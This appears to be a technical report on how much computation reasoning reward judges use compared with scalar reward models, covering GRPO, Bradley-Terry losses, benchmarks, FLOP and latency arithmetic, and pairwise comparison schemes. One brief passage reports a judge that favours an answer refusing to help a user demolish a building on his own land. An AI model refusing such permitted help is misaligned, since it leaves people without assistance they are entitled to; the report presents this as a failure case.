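# The compute cost of reasoning reward models compared with scalar reward models

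## How scalar reward models and reasoning judges produce a reward

A reward model grades a language model's answers, and developers train the language model on those grades. The idea comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a model learns to predict which one they would pick. That model then grades in their place, because people can't read every answer a training run produces. Reward models are usually language models themselves. A scalar reward model reads a prompt and an answer once and returns a number. A reasoning judge writes an assessment of hundreds or thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) before giving its verdict. Writing the assessment tends to make hard verdicts more accurate, but it takes far more computation, which a training run must repeat for every batch of answers.

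### One training step

Developers call the language model in training the policy. In one step of reinforcement learning the policy receives a batch of prompts and samples several answers to each, which form a group. The reward model scores the answers. The update then makes the answers that scored above their group's average more probable and the others less so. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method of this kind, the quantity that drives the update is the advantage, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, write as the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

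$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_{\text{group}}}{s_{\text{group}}}$$

If four answers get rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 4, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Rewards of 102, 103, 103 and 104 would give the same advantages, and so would 20, 30, 30 and 40. A reward model used this way therefore doesn't need an absolute scale, but it has to get the relative differences within a group right. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

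Some methods don't use numeric rewards. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses online direct preference optimization (online DPO), in which the policy writes two answers per prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the update raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser.

### The scalar reward model

To build a scalar reward model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small linear layer, the head, which turns the network's internal state at the last token into one number. Scoring an answer takes one forward pass, meaning one run of the text through the network. The training data, however, consist of comparisons and contain no scores, so something has to connect the two. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the standard connection from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952.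 It supposes that each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Put $p_i = e^{r_i}$, let $r(x,y)$ be the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ becomes

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

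Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. That amounts to minimizing, on average over the pairs,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that people chose. With equal scores the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference enters, so adding a constant to both scores changes nothing, and a score of, say, 4.5 means nothing by itself. This does no harm in GRPO, where subtracting the group mean removes the constant anyway.

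### Judges that write

A generative reward model keeps the ordinary output of a language model and produces its verdict as text. Its input $x$ holds instructions, the user's question and, in the usual form, two answers labelled A and B. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, write the probability of a judgment text $J = (w_1, \dots, w_T)$ followed by a verdict $v$ as

$$P(J, v \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid x, w_{<t}) \cdot P(v \mid x, J)$$

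The product describes how any language model writes, one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. In the last factor, the verdict depends on $J$ as well as on $x$. The judge writes $J$ because anything it works out there can change the verdict.

The content of $J$ depends on the judge. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) instructs its reasoning judge to classify the task first. For mathematics, code and questions that need domain knowledge, the judge solves the problem itself and then checks both answers against its own solution. For open conversation, it writes a list of criteria, weights and justifies them, and compares the answers on each one. In both cases, it writes its verdict last.

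A one-token judge omits $J$. It reads the same input and names A or B in its first output token, which takes a single forward pass, as Wu and colleagues note of the version they train. The probability of A against B is again a sigmoid of a difference, here between the network's raw outputs for the two tokens, so the arithmetic is much like Bradley-Terry. But a one-token judge takes both answers as input, while a scalar reward model takes only one at a time.

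### One prompt, two answers

Zhu and colleagues give an example of the difference. The question is what F-centers in crystallography are, how they arise and how they affect a crystal's appearance. An F-center is a defect in an ionic crystal, an electron trapped where a negative ion (an anion) is missing, and it gives the crystal color. Answer A explains this correctly. Answer B is just as fluent and has nearly the same layout, but one wrong word decides the choice, because B puts the electron in a *cation* vacancy, where a positive ion is missing.

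A scalar reward model would read the question with each answer in turn, return a number for each without writing any text, and prefer the answer with the higher number. Zhu and colleagues give no scalar scores for this pair, but *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports scores from an 8-billion-parameter scalar model for a very similar one. A correct answer about Schrödinger's cat that mentions quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer false, lowered the score to 4.47, and adding a clause to the end of the false answer raised it to 4.66. The error therefore changed the score by 0.01, while the extra clause changed it by 0.19. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give the longer false answer a 54 percent chance of being better than the correct one.

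The one-token judge reads the F-center question and both answers together and writes one token, B, which is the wrong verdict. The log probabilities of the two verdicts differ by 1.62, so B is about five times as probable as A.

Then the judge goes on to reason. It writes that A gives the standard definition, that "cation" gets the type of defect wrong, and that B is therefore less accurate for all its detail. Its final verdict is A. (Committing to a first verdict before the reasoning is a peculiarity of CAMEL; most reasoning judges give only the one at the end.)

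Zhu and colleagues chose this case to show the reasoning working, but they also report cases where it fails. In one, a user asks how best to demolish an old building on his own land. The judge prefers the answer that refuses to help, and when the researchers make it reason about the choice, its reasoning supports the refusal.

### Pairs, orders and votes

Scalar reward models judge each answer alone (pointwise), while the judges described so far compare two answers (pairwise). A reasoning judge can also work pointwise, and *J1* (2025) trains one of each kind. A pairwise judge sees both answers, which should help when they differ by only one word. But GRPO needs a number for each answer, which a pairwise verdict does not provide. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), whose judge accepts exactly two answers at a time, solves this by running a tournament of pairwise comparisons. It converts the wins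 and losses into Elo ratings, which serve as the rewards.

Pairwise judges can also have order bias, where the verdict depends on which answer comes first. *J1* measures this in two ways. Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders, and the flip rate is the share on which swapping the answers changes the verdict. A pointwise judge cannot have this bias, and the pointwise version of *J1* has higher consistent accuracy than the pairwise one.

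The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge twice, once with the responses in each order, which doubles the compute. Raychev and colleagues add the two verdicts and discard the pair if the sum is zero. An unreadable verdict counts as zero, so a pair can be kept on the basis of one verdict. They had also tried to train the judge to be consistent by giving correct verdicts a bonus when the judge's majority was right in both orders. The bonus had no effect because they trained the judge with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Within any group, the bonus doubled the reward of every correct verdict or of none, and the division cancelled the doubling.

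Voting addresses a different source of error, the randomness in a judge's reasoning. A judge normally samples its reasoning at random, so two runs on the same pair can end in different verdicts. Voting takes the majority verdict from several runs. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, using sixteen votes instead of one raised the 7-billion-parameter judge from 82.2 to 84.8 percent on the benchmark RewardBench, and the 32-billion-parameter judge from 91.2 to 91.9 percent. These gains are small for sixteen times as much generated text. Raychev and colleagues also found modest gains from five and from sixteen votes, but used one judgment per order during policy training to limit computation. Voting can only average out errors that vary from run to run, so it doesn't correct a mistake that most runs share. It normally doesn't help a scalar reward model, which gives the same text the same score each time.

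### Three benchmarks

Most published comparisons of reward models rely on three test sets. Each gives the model prompts with a better and a worse answer, and the score is how often the model picks the better one.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) is the oldest of these benchmarks. Its four main sections contain 2,985 such cases and cover ordinary chat, hard chat (trick questions and subtly wrong replies), safety and reasoning. Random guessing scores 50 percent.

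RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, tests for the weakness in the Schrödinger example. It has 1,327 prompts from chat, safety, mathematics and code. For most of them, one strong model wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so the judge cannot rely on recognizing the better writer. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the "easy" comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the "normal" ones the styles match, and in the "hard" ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Random guessing scores 50 percent at every level, but a model that rewards style can score lower on the hard comparisons. A leading scalar model of 2024 scored 46.6 percent on them.

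*JudgeBench* tests only correctness. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built it by sampling GPT-4o repeatedly on difficult questions with known answers and keeping those it got right only some of the time. The benchmark has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In 2024, GPT-4o did barely better than chance when asked for only a verdict, but *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports around 90 percent accuracy for several of this year's models in one of the two conditions it compares.

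A single verdict on JudgeBench is right half the time by luck, and Tan and colleagues use 50 percent as their baseline. But they run pairwise judges with the answers in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that flipped a fair coin each time would be right in both orders on only a quarter of the pairs, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. Scalar models score each answer separately and cannot contradict themselves in this way, so their chance score is 50 percent. The same JudgeBench score is therefore somewhat harder for a pairwise judge to reach than for a scalar model.

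### Why reasoning came in, and why its price matters

Generative reward models became a research topic in 2024. Proponents argued that readers can't see what led to a single number, and that scalar models struggled with tasks that require checking facts or following an argument. Early results were mixed. Lambert notes that generative models tended to trail existing reward models on the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues call much of the generative models' reasoning superficial.

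Models trained to reason at length scored higher as judges. With the same judging instructions, Tan and colleagues measured 56.6 percent on JudgeBench for GPT-4o and 75.4 percent for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Those are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. For o3-mini, only the reasoning effort varied, and the score rose from 70.6 percent at the low setting to 76.6 at medium and 80.9 at high. In 2025, *RM-R1*, *Reward Reasoning Model* and *J1* used reinforcement learning to train judges that reason before giving a verdict.

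Wu and colleagues estimate that generating hundreds of reasoning tokens takes orders of magnitude more compute than producing a scalar score, which they say limits the use of reasoning judges during training. Zhu and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter judge from *RM-R1* writes about 900 tokens per comparison on RewardBench and about 1,100 on RM-Bench. Much of this reasoning goes into easy comparisons. On RewardBench, the judge in *CAMEL* picks the right answer with its first token about 90% of the time.

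## What one judgment costs in arithmetic, time and memory

For two models of the same size, a judgment with 900 tokens of reasoning usually takes less than three times as much arithmetic as a one-token verdict. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), lists the difference in compute as 900-fold, which is the ratio of the token counts. The difference in time is larger than the difference in arithmetic, and it depends heavily on how many judgments the hardware handles at once.

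### Counting the operations

The usual unit of arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A language model consists mainly of large tables of numbers, its parameters or weights. To process a token, the model multiplies the token's internal representation by these weights and sums the results, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. A model with $P$ parameters that reads $T_{\text{in}}$ tokens and writes $T_{\text{out}}$ tokens therefore needs about

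$$C \approx 2P\,(T_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}})$$

operations. Reading a token costs as many operations as writing one.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, count in more detail. In a model with $L$ layers, $d$ numbers to represent each token and an intermediate size of $m$, a token takes $8d^2 + 4dm$ operations per layer. Such a layer has $4d^2 + 2dm$ weights, so this is the same two operations per weight. They then add the cost of attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it:

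$$C_{\text{attention}} \approx 4dL\left(\frac{T_{\text{in}}(T_{\text{in}}+1)}{2} + T_{\text{in}}T_{\text{out}} + \frac{T_{\text{out}}(T_{\text{out}}-1)}{2}\right)$$

The bracket, which the short formula omits, counts pairs of tokens, so it grows with the square of the text's length. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and $d = 4{,}096$, the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, attention adds about 4 percent on a judgment of 2,500 tokens. But for a token with 30,000 others before it, attention takes as many operations as all the weights together. The short formula is good enough for ordinary chat answers but gives too low a figure for a judge that has to read very long chains of reasoning.

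In a mixture-of-experts model, $P$ counts only the active parameters. Each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for the experts in a layer and the experts active per token. A model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, does roughly the arithmetic of a 3-billion-parameter model. It still needs memory for all 30 billion, and a large batch of different tokens will use most of the experts, so memory traffic falls by less than FLOPs do.

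### An example with two 8B models

In this illustrative example, a scalar reward model and a judge each have 8 billion parameters. The prompt is 200 tokens long, each of the two answers is 600, and the judge's instructions are 200. The scalar model reads the prompt with each answer in turn, 1,600 tokens in all, which takes $2 \times 8\times10^9 \times 1{,}600 \approx 2.6\times10^{13}$ FLOPs. The judge reads the instructions, the prompt and both answers, which also total 1,600 tokens, and then writes 900 tokens.

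| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | FLOPs | Relative to scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, both answers | 1,600 | 0 | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| One-token judge | 1,600 | 1 | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 1.0 |
| Reasoning judge, one vote | 1,600 | 900 | 4.0 × 10¹³ | 1.6 |
| Reasoning judge, both orders | 2,800 | 1,800 | 7.4 × 10¹³ | 2.9 |
| Reasoning judge, 16 votes, input read once | 1,600 | 14,400 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 10 |
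| Reasoning judge, 16 votes, input read each time | 25,600 | 14,400 | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 25 |

One reasoned verdict costs 1.6 times as much as two scalar scores. The 900-to-1 ratio of output tokens leaves out the reading, which both methods have to do and which is most of the work here. (It also comes from a comparison of two generative models. The survey files *CAMEL* under discriminative models, but its one output token is the first verdict of a one-token judge.)

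Generating sixteen votes with the judge takes ten times as many operations as scoring both answers with the scalar model, even if the judge reads its input only once. A scalar model with 80 billion parameters could score both answers with the same number of operations.

These ratios depend on length. If the answers are only 100 tokens long, the scalar model reads 600 tokens, the judge processes 1,500, and the ratio rises to 2.5. With answers of 5,000 tokens it falls to 1.09, because the judge's additional 900 tokens are few compared with the 10,400 that either model must read. Model size matters more than length. Using a 32-billion-parameter judge instead of the 8-billion-parameter one would quadruple the judge's compute, however many tokens it wrote.

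### Why writing takes longer than reading

In the first stage, prefill, a language model can process all its input tokens in parallel because they are available from the start. In the second stage, decode, it writes its output one token at a time and has to run once for each token.

Besta and colleagues use the standard distinction in parallel computing between work, the total number of operations, and depth, the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. Extra processors can share the work but cannot shorten the depth, which sets a lower limit on the time. A scalar score takes one forward pass, while a 900-token judgment takes about 900 in sequence. The ratio of 900 to 1 therefore describes depth fairly well but work poorly. Besta and colleagues also say that scalar rewards take considerably less compute than the policy's own text generation because the reward model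 doesn't have to decode. A reasoning judge does have to decode, so it loses this advantage.

Decoding is also slow because the processor has to fetch all the model's weights from memory for every token. In the usual 16-bit format, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a processor (GPU) common in AI training, can move about 3.35 terabytes per second and do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Fetching the weights once therefore takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

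At these peak speeds, which no real system reaches, the scalar model in the example processes its 1,600 tokens in 0.026 seconds, because it uses each weight it fetches from memory for hundreds of tokens. The judge processes its input in the same time, then takes 4.3 seconds to generate its output. A single judgment on an otherwise idle GPU therefore takes over 160 times as long as the two scalar scores, although it requires 1.6 times the arithmetic.

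### Batches and caches

Decoding many judgments together solves this problem, because each fetch of the weights then produces the next token for every judgment in the batch, in almost the same time as for one. Based on the figures above, about 300 simultaneous judgments would keep the arithmetic units busy. The scalar model gains much less from batching because its 1,600 input tokens are already enough to keep them busy.

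Memory usually prevents a batch of that size. While it decodes, the model stores the keys and values that attention uses for all earlier tokens, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This key-value cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token in a model with Llama 3 8B's dimensions, or 0.33 gigabytes for a finished judgment of 2,500 tokens. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the weights occupy 16, so at most about 195 judgments fit. The processor must also read their caches at every step, and in a full batch the caches are larger than the weights. Each step then takes about 20 milliseconds, and the batch needs 18 seconds for its 900 steps. Each judgment therefore takes 0.09 seconds to generate, plus 0.026 seconds to process the input. Batching thus lowers the ratio to the scalar model's time from over 160 to between four and five, but can't lower it to 1.6.

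None of this shortens the wait for a single judgment, which grows from 4 seconds to 18 or more in the full batch.

With prefix caching, the system computes the keys and values for text shared at the start of several inputs once, then reuses them. For sixteen votes on one comparison, this avoids processing the input fifteen more times and shrinks the stored cache from 40,000 tokens to 16,000, so about two and a half times as many votes fit into memory. Swapping the two answers removes most of the benefit because the texts diverge where the first answer begins. Both orders then share only the instructions and the prompt, which total 400 tokens in the example. A scalar model can reuse its prompt across all the answers in a group, which here would reduce the tokens it processes from 1,600 to 1,400.

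A GPU can also generate votes in parallel. In the example, sixteen votes take about 5.5 seconds on a GPU with no other work, compared with 4.4 seconds for one vote when the time to read the cache is included. Generating sixteen times as much text therefore takes about 25% longer.

Montgomery and colleagues measured these effects on a single H100 GPU with vLLM, a serving program that batches requests and caches prefixes. Their scorers check solutions to problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The scorers are a scalar model with 1.5 billion parameters and Heimdall, a reasoning judge with 32 billion parameters that checks each solution twice.

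| Solutions to check | Scalar model (seconds) | Reasoning judge (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 552 | about 11,000 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 657 | about 3,100 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 993 | about 2,400 |
| 32 | 1.66 | 3,424 | about 2,100 |
| 128 | 6.65 | 13,161 | about 2,000 |

The scalar model's time grows in proportion to the number of solutions from the start. The judge takes only 19 percent more time to check four solutions than one, but its time nearly doubles when the number of solutions rises from 16 to 32. By then, batching no longer saves much time, probably because the GPU has too little memory left for the cache. The model's 32 billion parameters in 16-bit format leave only 16 of the GPU's 80 gigabytes free.

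### What the published ratios measure

In the same experiment, the gap between the two models is much larger in seconds than in FLOPs. Montgomery and colleagues put the compute for checking 32 solutions at $4.1\times10^{14}$ FLOPs for the scalar model and $3.1\times10^{16}$ for Heimdall with one check per solution. The ratio is 76 in FLOPs and over 2,000 in seconds. Part of the discrepancy arises because the timing includes a second check per solution. Counting two checks in both measures raises the FLOP ratio to about 150, and the ratio in seconds is still about 14 times higher.

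Most of the FLOP ratio comes from model size rather than reasoning, since Heimdall has 21 times as many parameters as the scalar model. Everything else accounts for a factor of about 3.6. That is still large compared with the 1.6 in the worked example, because Heimdall's FLOP count implies well over 10,000 tokens per check. Montgomery and colleagues also removed the solver's reasoning from their scalar model's input, which further reduced the compute it needed.

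Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, report that their scalar models take less than 0.1 seconds per task and the generative ones more than 10 seconds, over 100 times as long. Here the fast model is the larger one, with 70 billion parameters to the reasoning judge's 32 billion. Both judge one answer at a time against a stated principle, such as clarity, and use the difference between the log probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the reward. The fast model writes no reasoning, so in this report's terms it is a pointwise one-token judge.

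Wang and colleagues describe reasoning judges as about two orders of magnitude slower "and more compute-intensive". The difference in speed follows from their timings, but the difference in compute is much smaller if compute means FLOPs. On an 800-token input, the 70-billion-parameter model needs $1.1\times10^{14}$ operations. The 32-billion-parameter judge would need $5.2\times10^{14}$, less than five times as many, even if its input and output filled all 8,192 tokens allowed in training.

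The survey's cost table also contains the lowest measured ratio between generative and discriminative models, about 5. For 1,000 samples of public data, it lists 18.7 seconds for a discriminative model and 92.5 for a generative one. On industrial data, the times are 21.3 and 106.1 seconds. The survey cites these figures as evidence of the gap between scalar and generative models in "relatively controlled settings", but this ratio is the hardest to interpret because the survey lists no hardware, batch size, model size or output length for it.

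These timings come from *Structural Reward Model* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a system that differs from an ordinary scalar reward model. Five side models, all versions of Llama 3 8B, first write notes on the answer's meaning, the entities it mentions, and its facts, style and quality. A scalar model then reads the prompt, the answer and all the notes, and returns a number. Liu, Liang and colleagues attribute the system's speed to the side models' ability to write in parallel, but they list as a limitation that it needs more computing resources than a scalar model. If the 18.7 seconds belong to this system, then the factor of 5 compares two methods that both generate text, and an ordinary scalar model would be faster still.

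Either way, the figures almost certainly describe throughput. A rate of 92.5 seconds per 1,000 samples is about 93 milliseconds per sample, in which an 8-billion-parameter model working on one sample at a time could write about 20 tokens on an H100. The ratio of 5 is close to the worked example's result for a full batch, so it is plausible for a well-run system, but it can't serve as a general estimate without the measurement conditions.

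| Source | Scorer without reasoning | Reasoning judge | Unit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery and colleagues | 1.5B, scalar | 32B, one check | FLOPs | 76 |
| Montgomery and colleagues | 1.5B, scalar | 32B, two checks | Seconds for 32 solutions, one H100 | about 2,100 |
| Wang and colleagues | 70B, one token | 32B | Seconds per task | over 100 |
| Liu, Liang and colleagues, public data | Discriminative, according to the survey | Generative | Seconds per 1,000 samples | 4.95 |
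| Liu, Liang and colleagues, industrial data | Discriminative, according to the survey | Generative | Seconds per 1,000 samples | 4.98 |
| Zhu and colleagues, RewardBench | One-token judge | 32B | Output tokens | about 900 |
| Zhu and colleagues, RM-Bench | One-token judge | 32B | Output tokens | about 1,100 |

All these figures leave out the compute used to train the judge. Wang and colleagues used 24 node-hours (on nodes with eight H100s each) to train the fast model and 512 to train the reasoning judge, although the judge has less than half as many parameters. They trained the judge with GRPO, so it wrote eight judgments per example before each update, and it went through the data three times instead of once. A developer trains each judge only once but uses compute for every judgment.

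### Three ways to match compute

Comparing the two kinds of reward model at equal compute requires choosing a measure of compute. Some studies count calls to the model. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compares a judge that assesses each step of a solution separately with one that assesses the whole solution eight times. The solutions average 7.56 steps, so the number of calls is about the same. Counting calls roughly matches the compute of two versions of the same judge, but it would be useless for comparing a judge with a scalar model, because a call to the judge might generate 900 tokens while a call to the scalar model generates none.

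Matching FLOPs gives a result that doesn't depend on hardware or software. In the worked example, one reasoned verdict from the 8-billion-parameter judge uses as many operations as two scores from a 12.5-billion-parameter scalar model.

Matching latency means giving both methods the same time to return a result. Latency is the relevant measure when the rest of the training loop has to wait for the rewards. On an otherwise idle GPU, a scalar model with more than a trillion parameters could finish processing its input before the judge finished generating its output, if a GPU could hold a model that large and run it at full speed.

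Matching the two kinds of model on price gives an answer in between. Wang and colleagues quote September 2025 market prices for Qwen3-32B, the base model for their judge, of 1.8 cents per million input tokens and 7.2 cents per million output tokens. Since output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, the judge's 1,600 input tokens and 900 output tokens cost as much as 5,200 input tokens, or 3.25 times the price of the scalar scores. If prices rise in proportion to model size, the same money would pay for a scalar model with 26 billion parameters. Developers who rent GPUs by the hour pay for time instead, as Montgomery and colleagues point out, and their bill depends on how full they can keep the batch. With the full batch of the worked example, a scalar model that cost the same as the judge would have about 37 billion parameters.

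Which method is more efficient can therefore depend on the unit. For one judgment, a scalar model with 30 billion parameters uses 2.4 times as many FLOPs as the 8-billion-parameter judge and costs about 15 percent more at those token prices, but on an empty H100 it would finish about 45 times sooner.

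## How many judgments a training step needs

A pairwise judge runs once per comparison, rather than once per answer like a scalar reward model, so the number of runs depends on which answers developers choose to compare. For a group of 16 answers, the usual schemes need 15 to 120 comparisons, or 240 if developers compare every pair in both orders. This choice can affect the compute used in a training step more than the reasoning does.

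NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on a small open language model, describes training steps with 128 prompts and 16 answers to each. With the 200-token prompts and 600-token answers from the 8B example, the policy writes about 1.2 million tokens per step. A scalar model scores the answers in 2,048 passes, reading 1.6 million tokens and writing none. The reasoning judge in that example also reads 200 tokens of instructions and writes 900 tokens of reasoning for each judgment.

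### All pairs

The most thorough scheme compares every answer in a group of $n$ with every other, which takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. That is 120 for a group of 16 and 15,360 for the whole step. The judge then writes 13.8 million tokens, about 11 times as many as the policy. Doubling the group size would double the number of tokens the policy writes but roughly quadruple the number the judge writes.

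The factor of 11 applies to a policy that generates only its answers. If the policy also generated 6,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, it would generate 13.5 million tokens, about as many as the judge. The judge may still read only the final answer, as it does for Nemotron 3 Nano. Prefix caching also helps a little. Because each answer comes first in several comparisons, caching cuts the input the judge has to process from 192,000 tokens per prompt to about 82,000, but the judge still generates as many tokens as before.

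The simplest way to turn verdicts into rewards is to count wins. If four answers, A to D, are in descending order of quality and the judge makes no mistakes, they win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. GRPO converts these counts into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

Real judges make mistakes, and more comparisons average some of them out. If each verdict is right 80 percent of the time and the errors are independent, an answer's share of wins has a standard error of 0.28 after two comparisons and 0.10 after fifteen. But averaging can't remove a shared error, such as a bias toward long answers, so the real benefit of comparing all pairs is smaller than this.

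Elo ratings, which come from chess, also allow for the strength of the opponents. Before answers $i$ and $j$ meet, their ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$ predict the chance $E_i$ that $i$ wins. The result $S_i$ (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) then moves the rating in proportion to the surprise:

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}, \qquad R_i \leftarrow R_i + K\,(S_i - E_i)$$

With $K = 32$, an answer gains 16 Elo points for beating an equally rated answer and 29 for beating one rated 400 points higher. Accounting for opponents' ratings adds little to counting wins when every answer is compared with every other, but it matters when each is compared with only a few.

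*Reward Reasoning Model* uses Elo with random matching. In each group of 8 answers, every answer is compared with four others chosen at random, for a total of 32 comparisons. Comparing every pair once would take only 28. Because some pairs come up twice, the random method also covers only about 23 of the 28 pairs on average. In a group of 16, it would take 64 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to cover every pair.

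### Rings, pivots and knockouts

A circular scheme compares the first answer with the second, the second with the third, and so on, until the last is compared with the first. This takes $n$ comparisons, or 2,048 for the step, and the judge writes 1.8 million tokens. Each answer appears once in each position, which offsets some of the order bias without adding comparisons.

With bare verdicts, though, the ring produces crude rewards. An answer can win only 0, 1 or 2 comparisons, and the result depends heavily on its neighbors, even when the judge makes no mistakes. If four answers, from best to worst, are A, B, C and D, and they sit in the ring in that order, then A wins twice, B and C win once each, and D never wins. If they sit in the order A, C, B, D instead, A and B win twice each, and C and D never win.

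A pivot scheme picks one answer and compares all the others with it. Judging each pair in both orders takes $2(n-1)$ comparisons, or 30 per prompt and 3,840 per step. Each answer's reward is its result against the pivot, so rewards are comparable across the group. But bare verdicts only sort the answers into better or worse than the pivot, and if the pivot is the best of the group, all the others get the same reward. The judge would have to give scores or margins to separate them. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *IRPM* that a related method, BRPO, samples one answer as the reference, and that the resulting loss in performance has not been explicitly measured.

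A knockout tournament pairs the answers at random and sends the winners to the next round. Each comparison eliminates one answer, so a tournament of $n$ answers takes $n-1$ comparisons, which is 15 per prompt and 1,920 per step. (Song and colleagues put the number of comparisons at roughly $n \log n$, but only the number of rounds grows with $\log n$.) The four rounds must run one after another, whereas the other schemes can run all their comparisons at once.

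A knockout finds a winner well but ranks the other answers poorly. Half the group loses in the first round and finishes without a win. Even with perfect verdicts, the second-best answer misses the final in 7 of 15 draws because it meets the best one earlier. *Reward Reasoning Model* uses knockouts only to pick the best of several answers, where the order of the others matters little. Its 32-billion-parameter judge reached 90.0 percent accuracy with a knockout and 90.3 percent with Elo ratings when choosing among eight solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems.

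| Scheme | Judgments per prompt | Judgments per step | Tokens written (millions) | FLOPs relative to scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 16 | 2,048 | 0 | 1 |
| All pairs | 120 | 15,360 | 13.8 | 23 |
| Four random opponents each | 64 | 8,192 | 7.4 | 12.5 |
| Pivot, both orders | 30 | 3,840 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| Circular | 16 | 2,048 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Knockout | 15 | 1,920 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Pointwise reasoning judge | 16 | 2,048 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

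These figures assume 8-billion-parameter models and no prefix caching. On one H100 running full batches at peak speed, judging all pairs would take about 30 minutes, the circular scheme 4 minutes, and the scalar model 27 seconds.

A judge can also read more than two answers at once. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, train policies on "k-wise" judgments, which compare $k$ answers. A judge that compared all 16 answers in a single call would read 10,000 tokens, about a twentieth of what it would read to compare every pair. Song and colleagues object that the scores from such a judge can shift when the set of answers changes. That should do little harm in GRPO if the judge sees the whole group in one call, because GRPO uses only the differences between scores within the group. Length may be the bigger problem, since *Reward Reasoning Model*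 limits its judge to two answers to leave room for the reasoning.

### Two Nemotron models

For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA chose the circular scheme over comparing all pairs because the number of comparisons becomes "prohibitively expensive" in large groups. The saving matters more because the judge has 22 billion active parameters and the policy has 3.2 billion, so the judge needs about seven times as much arithmetic per token.

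This judge avoids the ring's main weakness by giving scores. After its reasoning, it rates the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. It also gives the pair a ranking score $s_r$, from 1 if the first answer is far superior to 6 if the second is. The ranking score counts only when the two helpfulness scores are equal, in which case

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + (3.5 - s_r), \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j + (s_r - 3.5)$$

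If both answers get a 4 and the ranking score is 3, which indicates a slight preference for the first, the scores become 4.5 and 3.5. Each answer's base reward is its average score across its two comparisons. NVIDIA then adds adjustments for length.

The tiebreak can push two scores further apart than the helpfulness scale allows. With a ranking score of 1, for example, two answers rated 4 would end up at 6.5 and 1.5. This may not matter much, because a judge that rates two answers as equally helpful should rarely rank one as far superior. The scheme is close to pointwise scoring with two votes per answer, except that the judge always has a second answer for reference.

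For a later Nemotron model, the company went back to comparing all pairs because it wanted a high-quality training signal. With the same batch size, this takes 7.5 times as many comparisons per step as the circular scheme. The policy again has about 3 billion active parameters, and the judge has the same design. This stage of training lasts only about 30 steps, so the total is about 460,000 comparisons, rather than the 61,000 the circular scheme would have needed. The two models also differ in their earlier training, so we can't tell from their results which scheme is better.

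### Scoring each answer alone

A pointwise reasoning judge writes an assessment and a score for each answer, so it needs no matching scheme. It makes as many judgments as the circular scheme but processes fewer input tokens. It is difficult to train because reliable scores for single answers are expensive to collect.

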